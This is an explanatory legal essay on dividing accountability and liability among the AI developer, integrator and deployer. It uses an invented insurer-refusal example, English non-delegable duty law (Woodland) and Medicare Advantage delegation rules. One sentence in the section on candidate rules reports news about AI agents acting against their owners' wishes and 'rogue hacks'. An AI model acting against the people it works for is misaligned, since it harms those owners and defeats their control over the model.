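# Who answers for an AI system's behaviour when several firms build, sell and use it

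## How responsibility is divided in a chain of AI firms

When a company uses artificial intelligence to make a decision about a person, other companies have often shaped the result. One firm trained the underlying model, another built it into a product, and a third bought and used the product. If the decision is wrong and harms someone, courts and regulators have to work out which firm must explain what happened, correct it and bear the consequences. Accountability means having to do these things, and a firm always owes it to someone in particular: a regulator, the injured person or a contract partner. Liability, a narrower term, means a legal duty to pay for harm or suffer a penalty.

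Lawyers dealt with outsourced work long before AI, and they developed rules for it, such as those that make employers liable for their employees' carelessness and manufacturers liable for defective products. These rules are harder to apply to AI because the firm that supplies a model commonly keeps running it on its own computers and can change it after the sale, and nobody in the chain can predict exactly what the model will produce.

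### From the model to the patient

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes three common arrangements. A company may build a system in-house. It may build on another firm's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests to the other firm's. Or it may have a supplier build or adapt a system for it.

An invented example combines these last two. A 78-year-old woman breaks her hip, and her doctor asks her health insurer to approve three weeks in a rehabilitation facility. The insurer refuses, saying she can recover at home. Her family pays the $18,000 bill, and an outside doctor later finds that she needed the stay.

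Three firms had a part in that refusal. The *developer* trained a language model, adjusting its internal settings using a very large body of text, and sells access to it through an API. The *integrator*, a software vendor, turned this general model into a tool for insurers. It fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller, more specialised collection of text, in this case several years of old insurance claims. It also wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, and set up the tool to score each patient from 0 to 100 on how well she would manage at home. The *deployer*, the insurer, chose 70 as the score above which the tool recommends refusal and decided how long its staff may spend on each file. A doctor on its staff read the recommendation and signed the letter. The *affected person* is the patient, who has a contract with the insurer and has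 never heard of the other two firms.

Knowledge follows the same lines as control. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know the limits of their models but not the uses, while the firms at the other end know the uses and may be ignorant of the limits. Integrators sit in between, often smaller and less technically able than the developer, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. (Anyone who turns to that paper should know that its "deployer" is the integrator here, and its "user" the deployer.) In the example the division looks like this:

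| | Knows | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, test results and known weaknesses | That an insurer uses the model to judge hip fractures |
| Integrator | How the tool performed on old claims | How the developer trained and tested the model; what each insurer does with the scores |
| Deployer | Its patients, its refusals, its appeals | Weaknesses that the other firms found, or missed |
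| Employee who signs | The file on the screen | How the tool arrived at the score |
| Affected person | Her own condition | That software took part at all |

The doctor who signed made the last human decision before the letter went out and is therefore easy to blame, but may have had little chance to catch a mistake. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, are sceptical of this kind of safeguard. They imagine a therapist who supervises several AI chatbots, must step in when one raises an alert, and is blamed for failures without any real means of preventing them. They also compare finding mistakes in fluent machine-written text to hunting for discoloured pixels in a photograph. If the insurer allows four minutes a file, its doctor is in much the same position as the therapist. Reed and colleagues say the firm must prevent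 such rubber-stamping through training and procedures, so the doctor's signature does not relieve the insurer of responsibility.

Real chains are longer and more tangled. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model makers and used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers and application builders. A firm is "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is "downstream". A firm can be upstream in one deal and downstream in another, and some links run in circles, so Cen and colleagues describe the chain as a network. Their count of organisations is rough. It falls to about 4,500 when they drop those that appear only once or twice, and it does not reflect private deals.

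### Three questions inside one

Asking who is responsible for the refusal combines three questions: which firm must answer to the regulator, which must compensate the patient, and which bears the final cost after the firms have applied the contracts between them.

A regulator normally starts with the firm it supervises, here the insurer, which it can fine or order to reopen the case. Reed and colleagues find that most regulation focuses on the organisation using the AI, and that blaming the software has been a poor defence. Their clearest example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, then argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, holding that an organisation that deploys such a system and acts on its output is responsible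 for doing so.

Compensation is a matter of private law and varies by country. For England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts under a senior judge, published a fairly full but non-binding statement in July 2026. According to the summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, a member of the supporting expert group, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is a firm that builds a narrowly targeted application. The maker of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that had too little testing. If English law governed the example, the insurer and the vendor would both be exposed to liability, and the model firm much less so. The law firm Pinsent Masons infers from the same statement that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system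 can do without human input, so liability may shift towards developers as systems take over more of the work.

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, without any fault of one's own. The standard case is an employer being liable for an employee's carelessness. The insurer would be vicariously liable if its doctor signed negligently. Whittaker explains that it could not be vicariously liable for the AI tool, because the tool is not a legal person and so commits no wrong for which someone else could be liable. The patient therefore has to show that some person or firm was at fault, unless the insurer owed her a non-delegable duty. The insurer can have a contractor perform such a duty but remains liable for its performance.

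Both firms may have been at fault, for example if the vendor tested the tool badly and the insurer ignored a run of successful appeals. English courts sometimes relax the usual test of causation in such cases. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, the claimant may need to prove only that each breach "materially contributed" to it. The taskforce saw no reason in principle to exclude AI cases from this rule. If the firms are jointly and severally liable, the patient can collect the whole $18,000 from either one, and the firm that pays must then recover the other's share.

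Contracts can then shift the cost from one firm to another. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists indemnities, warranties and limits on liability among the terms that decide which firm in the chain bears the cost. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. Suppose the insurer pays the patient her $18,000 and holds an indemnity from the vendor capped at $10,000. The vendor pays the $10,000, leaving the insurer to cover $8,000 plus any fine. The vendor then turns to the model firm but recovers nothing, because the firm's standard terms exclude liability for what customers do with the service. This could happen even if the original mistake lay in the model, which often misread a common abbreviation in surgeons' notes.

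So the insurer answers to the regulator and compensates the patient, the vendor bears most of the compensation, and the firm whose model misread the notes pays nothing. Without the cap, the insurer would bear none of the $18,000. If the vendor went bankrupt, the insurer would bear all of it. The patient's claim against the insurer is the same in all three cases, because she was not a party to the deals between the firms.

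### Many hands

When many people contributed to an outcome, it may be impossible to assign responsibility to any one of them. This is known as the "many hands" problem. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers produce a special form of it, because groups build them and often include parts that others made. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies the argument to machine learning.

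Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, think most work on the problem has wrongly looked for the people who contributed to an outcome inside a single organisation. Software firms used to buy a component and build it into their own product. Now the supplier often keeps control of the component and runs it as a service. In the example, the model firm could update its model overnight and the vendor's tool would score patients differently the next morning, even though nobody at the vendor or the insurer had changed anything.

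Faults pass along the same connections. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every application that relies on it inherits the weakness. Cobbe and colleagues warn that testing components separately gives limited assurance, because a guarantee that holds for each one may fail when firms combine them. The firm that notices a fault may not know where in the chain it began.

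Cobbe and colleagues call this limited view the "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows its direct partners, perhaps its partners' partners, and little beyond that. This makes risk hard to assess. To judge the danger of the rehabilitation tool properly, someone would need to know both how the developer made the model and how the insurer uses it, and in many chains no firm knows both. Cobbe and colleagues even doubt that risk management, on which much AI regulation depends, is suitable for such systems at all. They expect checks on customers' identities and purposes to let suppliers see only a step or two further along the chain. Records of where data flows would also help.

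The other half of their account is the imbalance of power between firms. The vendor depends on the model firm far more than the model firm depends on one vendor among thousands, so small customers get standard contracts they can't negotiate. In these, suppliers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service and disclaim liability for what happens through its use. Data protection law can make the mismatch worse because it tends to treat the customer as the "controller", the party in charge and mainly responsible, and the supplier as a "processor" acting on instructions, even where the customer is a small company that could not instruct the supplier about anything important. The EU's highest court looks at who actually has control rather than at the contract's labels, but someone still has to bring a case or a regulator has to investigate.

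Cobbe and colleagues argue from the structure of the industry and from examples. They do not measure how often firms lack the relevant information, and they make no concrete proposal. They also concede that a single organisation may sometimes be the right one to hold to account. Control spread across several firms does not prove that liability should be spread too. A review of their paper in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, mentions that the many hands problem has already led some to argue for strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove fault, or for enterprise liability, under which the business as a whole pays. Either would get the patient compensation without anyone identifying who was at fault. It would do less for a regulator who wants the tool fixed, because fixing it requires finding what went wrong.

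### Why the last firm may not know its own risks

Regulators usually assume that a business can foresee and control the risks of what it does. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm at the end of an AI chain may not even know about those risks.

A supplier may know about a risk and not disclose it, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality. For example, the model firm's own tests might have revealed the trouble with surgeons' abbreviations, but the firm never shared the results. A supplier may also create a risk without knowing it. The vendor's old claims could date from years when insurers refused too many stays, in which case fine-tuning taught the model to repeat those refusals and nobody noticed. The hardest risks to guard against are those that come from a combination of factors. For example, the vendor's system prompt asks for short summaries, the model tends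 to drop details about what a patient cannot do when it writes briefly, and the insurer's staff read only the summary. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together they cause harm once the insurer starts using the tool.

The UK government once reached a similar view in the early findings of a review of liability rules. Pinsent Masons reported that businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks from further up the chain that they could not fully understand or mitigate. Brown makes the same point about small companies that serve customers directly, and concludes that information has to flow down the chain and reports of problems have to flow back up.

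Reed and colleagues argue that the regulated firm, the last in the chain, should remain primarily responsible because it governs the service in which the AI acts, even if it cannot control every output. They argue that developers and integrators should answer as well, each according to its contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent the harm.

An insurer buying an AI system could use its contracts to demand information and promises from suppliers. British financial regulators already require the firms they supervise to obtain such terms when they outsource IT, which has pushed suppliers into offering them. But the insurer has to know what to ask for, and Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making promises about AI that acts on its own, because the main risk is so unpredictable. Regulators could publish a list of what buyers should obtain. They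 could also supervise the largest suppliers directly, but this would create overlapping national rules and draw complaints from foreign governments.

The paper also briefly mentions a perverse incentive. Careful monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a problem, so a firm that expects punishment for what it knew has a reason not to look. For example, an insurer in that position has a reason not to study its own appeals.

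The paper is legal analysis and discloses funding from Microsoft, a large supplier of AI services. It recommends leaving primary responsibility with the customer, which suits such a company, but also bringing suppliers under their customers' regulators, which suits it less. Its argument is about regulation and does not settle who should compensate the patient.

### Candidate rules

Lawmakers are undecided too. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for a replacement. In the United States, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that act against their owners' wishes. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that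 several senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users.

The simplest rule is that the deployer answers for everything. The patient then has to pursue only the insurer, which she already deals with, and the insurer has good reason to choose its suppliers carefully. But the insurer will also pay for faults it could not see or fix, and its chance of recovering the cost from its suppliers depends on its bargaining power.

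Another approach is to hold each firm responsible for what it controls. Percy and d'Avila Garcez favour a version of this in which "each layer is accountable for its contribution" and firms pass assurances from one layer to the next through documents, certificates and contracts. This works only if somebody can trace the refusal to the training, the system prompt or the threshold. Researchers have begun to test how well people can do this, in experiments on system prompts and on chains of models.

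A court or legislature could instead treat the developer as a manufacturer, liable for a defective product whether or not it was careless. This is attractive because a developer can fix a fault for all its customers at once. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use against which to judge whether it is defective. Whittaker also notes that in England, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is currently unlikely to cover pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform there, intends to review this.

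Finally, all the firms at fault could be jointly and severally liable. The patient would not have to work out each firm's share, or worry that one of them had gone bankrupt. But a rich firm that played a small part in the harm might have to pay for the others.

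## A school swimming lesson and the law of outsourced duties

If English law applied, the patient with the broken hip could recover damages from her insurer without proving it was careless, provided it owed her a non-delegable duty. The leading case on when such a duty exists is about a school swimming lesson.

On 5 July 2000 Annie Woodland, aged ten, went with her class from Whitmore Junior School to a pool in Basildon, Essex. The lesson was part of the curriculum and took place in school hours, and a class teacher came along. A swimming teacher, Ms Burlinson, took Annie's group, and a lifeguard, Ms Maxwell, was on duty. Annie got into difficulties, and by the time anyone noticed, she was "hanging vertically in the water". She survived with a serious brain injury from lack of oxygen.

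Essex County Council, the authority responsible for the school, employed neither woman. It had a contract with Beryl Stopford, who traded as Direct Swimming Services and supplied them both. Annie's lawyers argued that the council was still liable for the women's negligence. The High Court struck out that part of the claim before any trial, and the Court of Appeal agreed by two to one. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013).

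No court had yet heard evidence, so the ruling established only that the council would be liable if the contractors had been negligent. The case went to trial in 2015. The law firm Ashfords reports in *Woodland the case continues* that the judge found both the teacher and the lifeguard at fault for not noticing sooner that Annie was drowning.

### Why vicarious liability did not reach the council

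Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, began with vicarious liability. Courts have extended it beyond employment to very similar relationships, such as that between a Catholic order and its brothers, but never to people who are truly in business for themselves, as Stopford appeared to be.

The argument therefore depended on what the council's own duty required. The court decided that the council had to see that whoever taught the lesson took care. A narrower reading would have required the council only to be careful in what it did itself, such as choosing a contractor. Under the court's reading, a contractor's carelessness puts the council in breach of its own duty even if the council itself made no mistake.

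Lady Hale, who agreed, explained the result with three imaginary girls, each hurt in a carelessly run swimming lesson. Amelia goes to an expensive private school, which is liable under its contract with her parents. Belinda's large state school employs its own swimming staff and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's small state school uses an outside firm, so she alone could not sue her school unless it owed her a non-delegable duty. Lady Hale thought the public would find that hard to understand.

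The idea is much older than the outsourcing of public services. In an 1883 case, a builder working for one householder cut carelessly into a wall shared with the house next door, and both houses partly collapsed. Lord Blackburn held that the householder could hire a builder and take an indemnity from him, but remained liable to the neighbour.

### The five features

Leaving aside cases about highways and hazardous work, Lord Sumption found five features in the situations where courts had recognised a non-delegable duty:

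1. The injured person is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection. Prisoners and care home residents are likely to qualify too.
2. Before the accident, the two already had a relationship that put the person in the defendant's custody, charge or care. From it a court can infer a positive duty to protect her, which goes beyond the ordinary duty not to injure people.
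3. She has no control over how the defendant performs that duty, whether through its own staff or through others.
4. The defendant has handed a contractor some function that is an integral part of the duty, and with it the defendant's care of the person and the control that goes with that care.
5. The contractor was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

Annie's case had all five, provided she could prove negligence. Lord Sumption showed the limits of the duty by approving three earlier decisions that found no liability. An education authority was not liable for a careless taxi firm, because its duty was only to arrange and pay for children's transport. The Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital that treated soldiers' families, because it had arranged the treatment but had not undertaken to provide it. A hospital was not liable for an outside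 laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample when the person concerned was not under its care.

Lady Hale warned against reading the list as a statute. She expected courts to work out the boundaries case by case, and they have begun to. Ashfords describes a later case in which a court applied the test to the Home Office and held it liable for its agent's negligent medical treatment. The agent had given the claimant an anti-malarial drug that caused a severe psychotic reaction.

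### The ordinary rule and its American exceptions

Someone who hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence. Non-delegable duties are an exception, and Lord Sumption wanted to stop "the exception from eating up the rule". American courts often take the rule from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Esposito's *A Court's Silence Broken* attributes the rule to the hirer's lack of control over how the contractor works. The rule has so many exceptions that a Minnesota court in 1937 thought it mattered mainly as a "preamble to the catalog of its exceptions" (quoted in Haynes Boone's *Construction Law Practice Tip*).

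Some of these exceptions apply only if the hirer did something wrong. In negligent selection, the wrong is choosing a contractor carelessly. In *Pedro Alonzo v. Richard Menholt*, a Minnesota Supreme Court case, a farm had hired another farm to haul its sugar beets. The haulier's driver, who had recent speeding tickets, was involved in a crash, and the injured man and his wife sued the farm that had hired the haulier. The trial court accepted that a claim for negligent selection exists, although the state's highest court had not expressly adopted it. An insurer that bought a scoring tool without asking how well it had performed could face the same kind of claim.

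A hirer can also be liable if it keeps control of part of the work and uses that control carelessly. In a case before the Illinois Supreme Court in 2016, the plaintiff alleged that a railway had failed to plan or supervise a demolition project. The insurer in the hip-fracture example kept control of the score that triggered a refusal and the time its doctors could spend on a file. If it set either carelessly, it is at fault no matter who built the tool.

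The Restatement has more than one rule for unusually dangerous work. Under one, the hirer is liable for its own failure to require or arrange special precautions. Under another, the hirer is liable if the contractor fails to take them, even if the contract required them and the hirer did nothing wrong. These rules cover physical harm, so they might apply to a model that steers heavy machinery but are unlikely to apply to one that scores insurance claims.

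The last exception, the closest American equivalent to *Woodland*, covers duties that the law places on the hirer personally. Here too, the contractor's negligence is enough to make the hirer liable. Such duties can come from statutes, local ordinances, contracts or the common law, according to *Selection of Independent Contractor Liability*. Haynes Boone gives the example of a landlord who takes on a task for a tenant, even as a favour, and remains liable if a contractor does it badly. Medicare's rule that private insurers keep "ultimate responsibility" for delegated work applies the same idea to their dealings with a regulator. The newest part of the American Law Institute's *Torts* has a separate section on non-delegable duties that do not involve physical harm. That could matter for AI, because a wrong decision about a loan, a job or a benefit usually costs the affected person money.

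### Should a careful hirer have to pay?

Lord Sumption reasoned that the control that matters for liability is control over the injured person. A school has this control over its pupils, because the law obliges parents to have their children educated and the children must do as they are told at school. On his account, a hirer can be liable even with no control over the contractor's work, so a school's inability to direct an independent swimming teacher's every move does not rule out liability.

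Parents' dependence on the school also supports holding it liable. They generally know nothing about its contractors and have no say in choosing them, so only the school can check whether they are competent. Liability gives it a reason to check, but a school that chooses carelessly is already liable for its own negligence, so the non-delegable duty makes a difference only when the school chose with care. The duty adds a reason to keep watching the contractor, to insist on insurance, and to keep work in-house if nobody can check it properly.

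A contractor may also be unable to pay damages. The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued in 1956 that only the party at fault should be liable, and that contractors were often richer than the people who hired them. Lady Hale replied that large organisations now outsource to much poorer firms with little or no insurance. The *Woodland* trial supported her point. Local Government Lawyer reports that the lifeguard was insured but the swimming teacher was not. The council sought a share of the damages from the lifeguard. If Annie had been able to sue only the two women, she would have depended on the lifeguard's insurance.

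Williams's objection is stronger for AI. A small clinic may buy from an integrator that relies on one of the richest companies in the world, and it seems odd to make the clinic pay for the model's mistakes. But a non-delegable duty only adds a defendant, so the patient can still sue the supplier. The duty determines who bears the loss when a supplier is bankrupt or is protected by a contract the clinic could not negotiate. Someone has to bear it, and the clinic, unlike the patient, at least chose the supplier.

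The main objection is that a non-delegable duty is unfair because it makes a careful hirer liable for someone else's carelessness, when negligence law normally makes people liable only for their own. Reed and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about AI regulation, noting that responsibility for a human agent's acts or a machine's failure is not normally absolute, and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions were taken.

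The other worry is cost. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* recounts that in the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Tomlinson feared a "chilling effect" in which education authorities might stop offering activities that they could not provide with their own staff. Lord Sumption replied that until fairly recently schools' own employees did most of this work, and the authorities were vicariously liable for them, so the burden was largely an old one. That answer works only partly for AI. If a hospital replaces a radiologist's reading of a scan with a program's, it was already liable for careless readings and should not escape liability by changing its method. But if the program also screens every scan for rare diseases that no employee ever looked for, the liability is new, and the hospital might reasonably hesitate to switch that function on.

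### Can software be an employee?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a draft of its statement on AI harms for consultation in January 2026 and the final text that July. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, describes existing law on unintentional harm. It does not bind judges, though Whittaker notes that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Few AI liability cases have reached the courts.

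The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. That might suggest treating a model like a member of staff, with the firm that uses it in the employer's place. The taskforce rejects this. Traditionally, as Mishcon de Reya explain, the law has held people liable for their own voluntary acts or for those of a human agent acting for them. Since software is not a legal person, it cannot be an employee or agent for whose wrongs someone else is vicariously liable. (Whether a software vendor can be an employer's agent under US discrimination law is a different question, because the vendor is a legal person.)

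A model's autonomy does not necessarily excuse the firms behind it either. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the taskforce compared the model to a child. When a careless adult gives a child the chance to cause harm, the child's decision does not usually break the chain of causation, even if it was deliberate. By analogy, a firm could be liable for a harmful output even if nobody directly instructed the model to produce it.

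This leaves a gap, which Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes in a medical setting. A doctor reasonably relies on an AI tool's wrong output, and the patient is harmed. The hospital's lawyers will argue that the doctor was not negligent, so there is no wrong for which the hospital could be vicariously liable.

The final statement deals with non-delegable duties, which the draft did not. In its example, an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, buys a diagnostic tool from an outside firm. The trust cannot defend itself by blaming the firm for a defect, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the trust could be liable even after taking every reasonable step to keep patients safe.

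### A hospital, an insurer and a retailer

Suppose three organisations use products built on the same bought-in model. A hospital uses one to read patients' scans, an insurer to recommend which treatments to refuse, and a retailer to answer customers' questions. The features Lord Sumption set out apply very differently to these three uses.

| Feature | Hospital | Insurer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
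| Vulnerable or dependent person | Yes | Often ill, but dependent on the insurer for money | Rarely |
| In the organisation's care, with a positive duty to protect her | Yes, once it accepts her for treatment | Probably not | No |
| No control over how the organisation does its work | Yes | Yes | Yes, though she can shop elsewhere |
| Integral function handed over, along with care of the person | Diagnosis is integral; whether a software supplier takes on any care is arguable | The decision on the claim, but no care | Customer service, but no care |
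| Supplier negligent in that function | She must prove it | She must prove it | She must prove it |

The hospital is the clearest case, but the last two features could still be hard to establish. If radiologists use the program much as they would a magnifying glass, it is hard to say that its supplier has taken over any part of a patient's care. But if the program reads every scan on the supplier's computers and shows radiologists only those it flags, the supplier is doing work that the hospital would once have given to its staff or to another clinic. The laboratory case would not help the hospital here, because this patient is under the hospital's care.

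The requirement of negligence is a bigger obstacle. *Woodland* requires a hospital to ensure that others take care, but not to guarantee the result. A tool can be faulty even though its makers were careful, and Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. The summaries of the NHS example use the words "defect" or "fault" for the problem in the tool, whereas *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) restates the *Woodland* rule as one about the contractor's negligence. If courts follow the judgment, a patient harmed by a carefully built tool that failed unpredictably may be unable to recover damages from anyone. Holding the hospital liable for any defect would go further than the Supreme Court did. Strict product liability might help the patient if the AI was built into a scanner but, as Clyde &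 Co point out, probably not if it was a chatbot.

Even if a supplier was careless, the patient has to prove it, and the supplier will hold most of the evidence. According to Mandagere, courts may interpret the evidence in her favour if a defendant should have kept records and did not.

A hospital that pays compensation can try to recover money from its suppliers under their contracts, or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one liable party claim a share from another liable for the same damage. It is more likely to claim against the integrator than against the developer of the general-purpose model. According to A&O Shearman, the maker of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A&O Shearman call firms caught between customers and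 powerful suppliers the "squeezed middle". Insurance may not cover the shortfall either. Clyde & Co warn that some policies don't make clear whether they cover losses from AI.

The insurer is more like the authority that hired the taxis. It promises to pay for rehabilitation, not to provide it, so the hip patient is never in its care, even though she depends on its decision. *Woodland* therefore probably doesn't help her, but her contract may. Lord Sumption observed that someone who contracts to do work carefully is normally taken to promise that it will be done carefully, whoever does it. If she can show that her policy obliges the insurer to assess her claim carefully, the insurer cannot avoid that obligation by giving the assessment to a vendor.

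The retailer's customer is not in anyone's care and can take her business elsewhere. She does not need a non-delegable duty if the chatbot misleads her, because the false statement may itself give her a claim. The taskforce's chairman, Sir Geoffrey Vos, said in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026) that businesses are likely to be liable when their chatbots harm consumers by giving them false information. A&O Shearman explain that courts will probably treat a chatbot's words as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority.

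The same retailer does owe its own staff a non-delegable duty, though, because English employers must provide a safe system of work. If it buys a model to direct forklift trucks around a warehouse, and the vendor's careless design causes a truck to hit a worker, the retailer is liable to the worker even if it chose the vendor carefully.

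## Medicare Advantage: the insurer stays responsible for delegated work

An English court would probably not find that the hip patient's insurer owed her a non-delegable duty. In the United States, a 78-year-old like her would be eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. If she chose a Medicare Advantage plan, she would get her benefits from a private insurer that the government pays. The insurer, officially a Medicare Advantage organisation, signs a contract with the agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, not the law firm of the same name). Through that contract, the government imposes something close to a non-delegable duty on the insurer.

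Insurers delegate much of their work to other firms, which sell plans, process claims, run call centres and decide requests for prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before treatment for the insurer to pay for it. CMS first issued its rules for this delegation in 1998, long before language models could do such work.

### Who counts as a delegated entity

The current rules are in eCFR's *Application Procedures and Contracts for Medicare Advantage Organizations*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Section 422.500 defines three kinds of delegated entity:

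- A *first tier entity* has a written arrangement with the insurer to provide administrative or health care services for someone eligible for Medicare.
- A *downstream entity* has a written arrangement somewhere below that one. The chain continues down to whoever ultimately provides the service.
- A *related entity* shares ownership or control with the insurer. It also performs some of the insurer's management functions, provides services to members, or leases property or sells materials to the insurer for more than $2,500 in a contract period.

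For example, an insurer might hire a marketing organisation, which hires a brokerage, which hires sales agents. The marketing organisation is a first tier entity, and the brokerage and agents are downstream entities.

Ownership can change a supplier's status. A company that only sells materials to an insurer is a related entity if both belong to the same group, but not otherwise.

### What the contracts must contain

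Under section 422.504(i), the insurer "maintains ultimate responsibility" for complying with its Medicare contract, whatever arrangements it has made with others. If a vendor refuses treatment that Medicare covers, the insurer has broken its contract with CMS, even if it chose the vendor carefully. CMS still considers how culpable the insurer was, and whether it reported the problem itself, when deciding how severely to respond.

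The insurer must also put certain terms into its contracts with delegated entities. Each contract must:

- specify the delegated activities and what the delegated entity has to report;
- state that the insurer monitors performance on an ongoing basis;
- provide for revoking the delegation, or for some other remedy, if CMS or the insurer finds the work unsatisfactory;
- require the delegated entity to follow Medicare law and CMS's instructions;
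- forbid hospitals, doctors and other providers to charge members for fees that the insurer owes.

Delegated entities must also agree to let the government inspect their books, contracts and computer systems. Officials can go directly to the delegated entity, normally after telling the insurer. The right to inspect lasts for ten years after the contract period ends or an audit is completed, whichever is later. For an AI vendor, it would presumably cover the system prompt, the threshold settings and the stored scores. But inspection is of little use if the developer has since withdrawn the model version that produced those scores. The insurer must also keep its own records for ten years, but the regulation lists mostly contracts and financial documents and does not mention software versions.

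If the insurer lets another organisation choose contractors or subcontractors, the insurer must keep the right to approve, suspend or terminate those arrangements. An insurer whose vendor chooses the underlying AI model could use this right to reject a developer that refuses to share its test results.

The required contract terms do not include indemnities, so the insurer and the vendor decide between themselves who pays for a mistake. The responsibility clause is a promise to CMS, so it does not give the patient a claim for damages. Her usual remedy is to appeal, first to the insurer, then to an independent reviewer, and if necessary through further stages that end in court.

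### The compliance programme

Section 422.503 requires every insurer to run a programme to prevent, find and correct breaches of Medicare's rules. The insurer must appoint a compliance officer, who reports to senior management and periodically to the board. This officer can work for the insurer, its parent or a corporate affiliate, but not for a delegated entity. Otherwise a vendor's employee could be judging whether the insurer should discipline the vendor.

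The insurer can still pay outside firms to do audits, monitoring and training. It must also give its delegated entities a way to report problems confidentially and, if they choose, anonymously. An engineer at the AI vendor who noticed the tool was misreading surgeons' notes should therefore be able to tell the insurer without going through a manager.

The regulation is less demanding about the lower levels of the chain. It requires the insurer to have a system for monitoring its own compliance and that of its first tier entities, but that passage does not name downstream entities. In practice, the insurer supervises the vendor and relies on the vendor to supervise the firms below it.

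According to *MA Oversight and Beneficiary Protection Guidance*, the employees who monitor a delegated entity must be qualified to assess its work. An insurer that delegates decisions about mental health care, for instance, must have suitably credentialed professionals review them. By the same reasoning, an insurer that delegates to an AI vendor needs both clinicians who can recognise a bad refusal and someone who understands how the tool could have produced it.

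### Is the model developer a delegated entity?

Suppose the vendor in the hip-fracture example sells a scoring tool and also employs nurses and doctors who review requests for rehabilitation and issue decisions in the insurer's name. The tool scores each patient using a language model, which the vendor accesses through the developer's API.

The vendor is clearly a first tier entity. It contracts with the insurer to provide an administrative service, and CMS's *Compliance Program Guidelines* (2012), a chapter of the agency's manual for insurers, lists utilisation management among the functions that remain subject to Medicare's requirements when an insurer delegates them. Utilisation management means deciding whether treatment is necessary and whether the insurer should pay for it.

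It is less clear whether the developer is a downstream entity. It has a written arrangement with the vendor, one level below the vendor's arrangement with the insurer. If running the model counts as providing part of the administrative service, the developer is a downstream entity. But if the model is only a tool the vendor uses, like its telephones, the chain of delegation ends with the vendor.

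The manual excludes firms whose contracts have nothing to do with the insurer's Medicare functions, such as an estate agent who finds it office space. For less obvious cases it offers eight factors, which point in different directions for the two suppliers:

| Factor | Review vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Function performed | Reviewing requests for treatment | Running a general-purpose model |
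| Must the insurer perform it under its Medicare contract? | Yes | No, though the reviews now depend on it |
| Direct effect on members | Large | Only through the vendor's tool |
| Contact with members | Yes, if it sends the letters | None |
| Access to members' health information | Yes | Yes, if the API receives patient records |
| Authority to make decisions | Yes | None |
| Opportunity for fraud, waste or abuse | Considerable | Small |
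| Risk of harming members or breaking Medicare's rules | High | Real, if the model misreads notes |

The factors have no fixed weights. A developer that sells the same model to everyone on standard terms is probably not a delegated entity. The case for treating it as one is much stronger if it adapts the model for coverage decisions and receives patient records. The case is weaker if the vendor downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, because the developer then has no access to the records and provides no continuing service.

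A licensor of finished software falls between the two. It looks much like any other office supplier if the insurer's employees use the program to find files. But if the program applies the licensor's rules to decide which requests staff should refuse, the licensor is performing part of the review, even if the contract describes its role differently.

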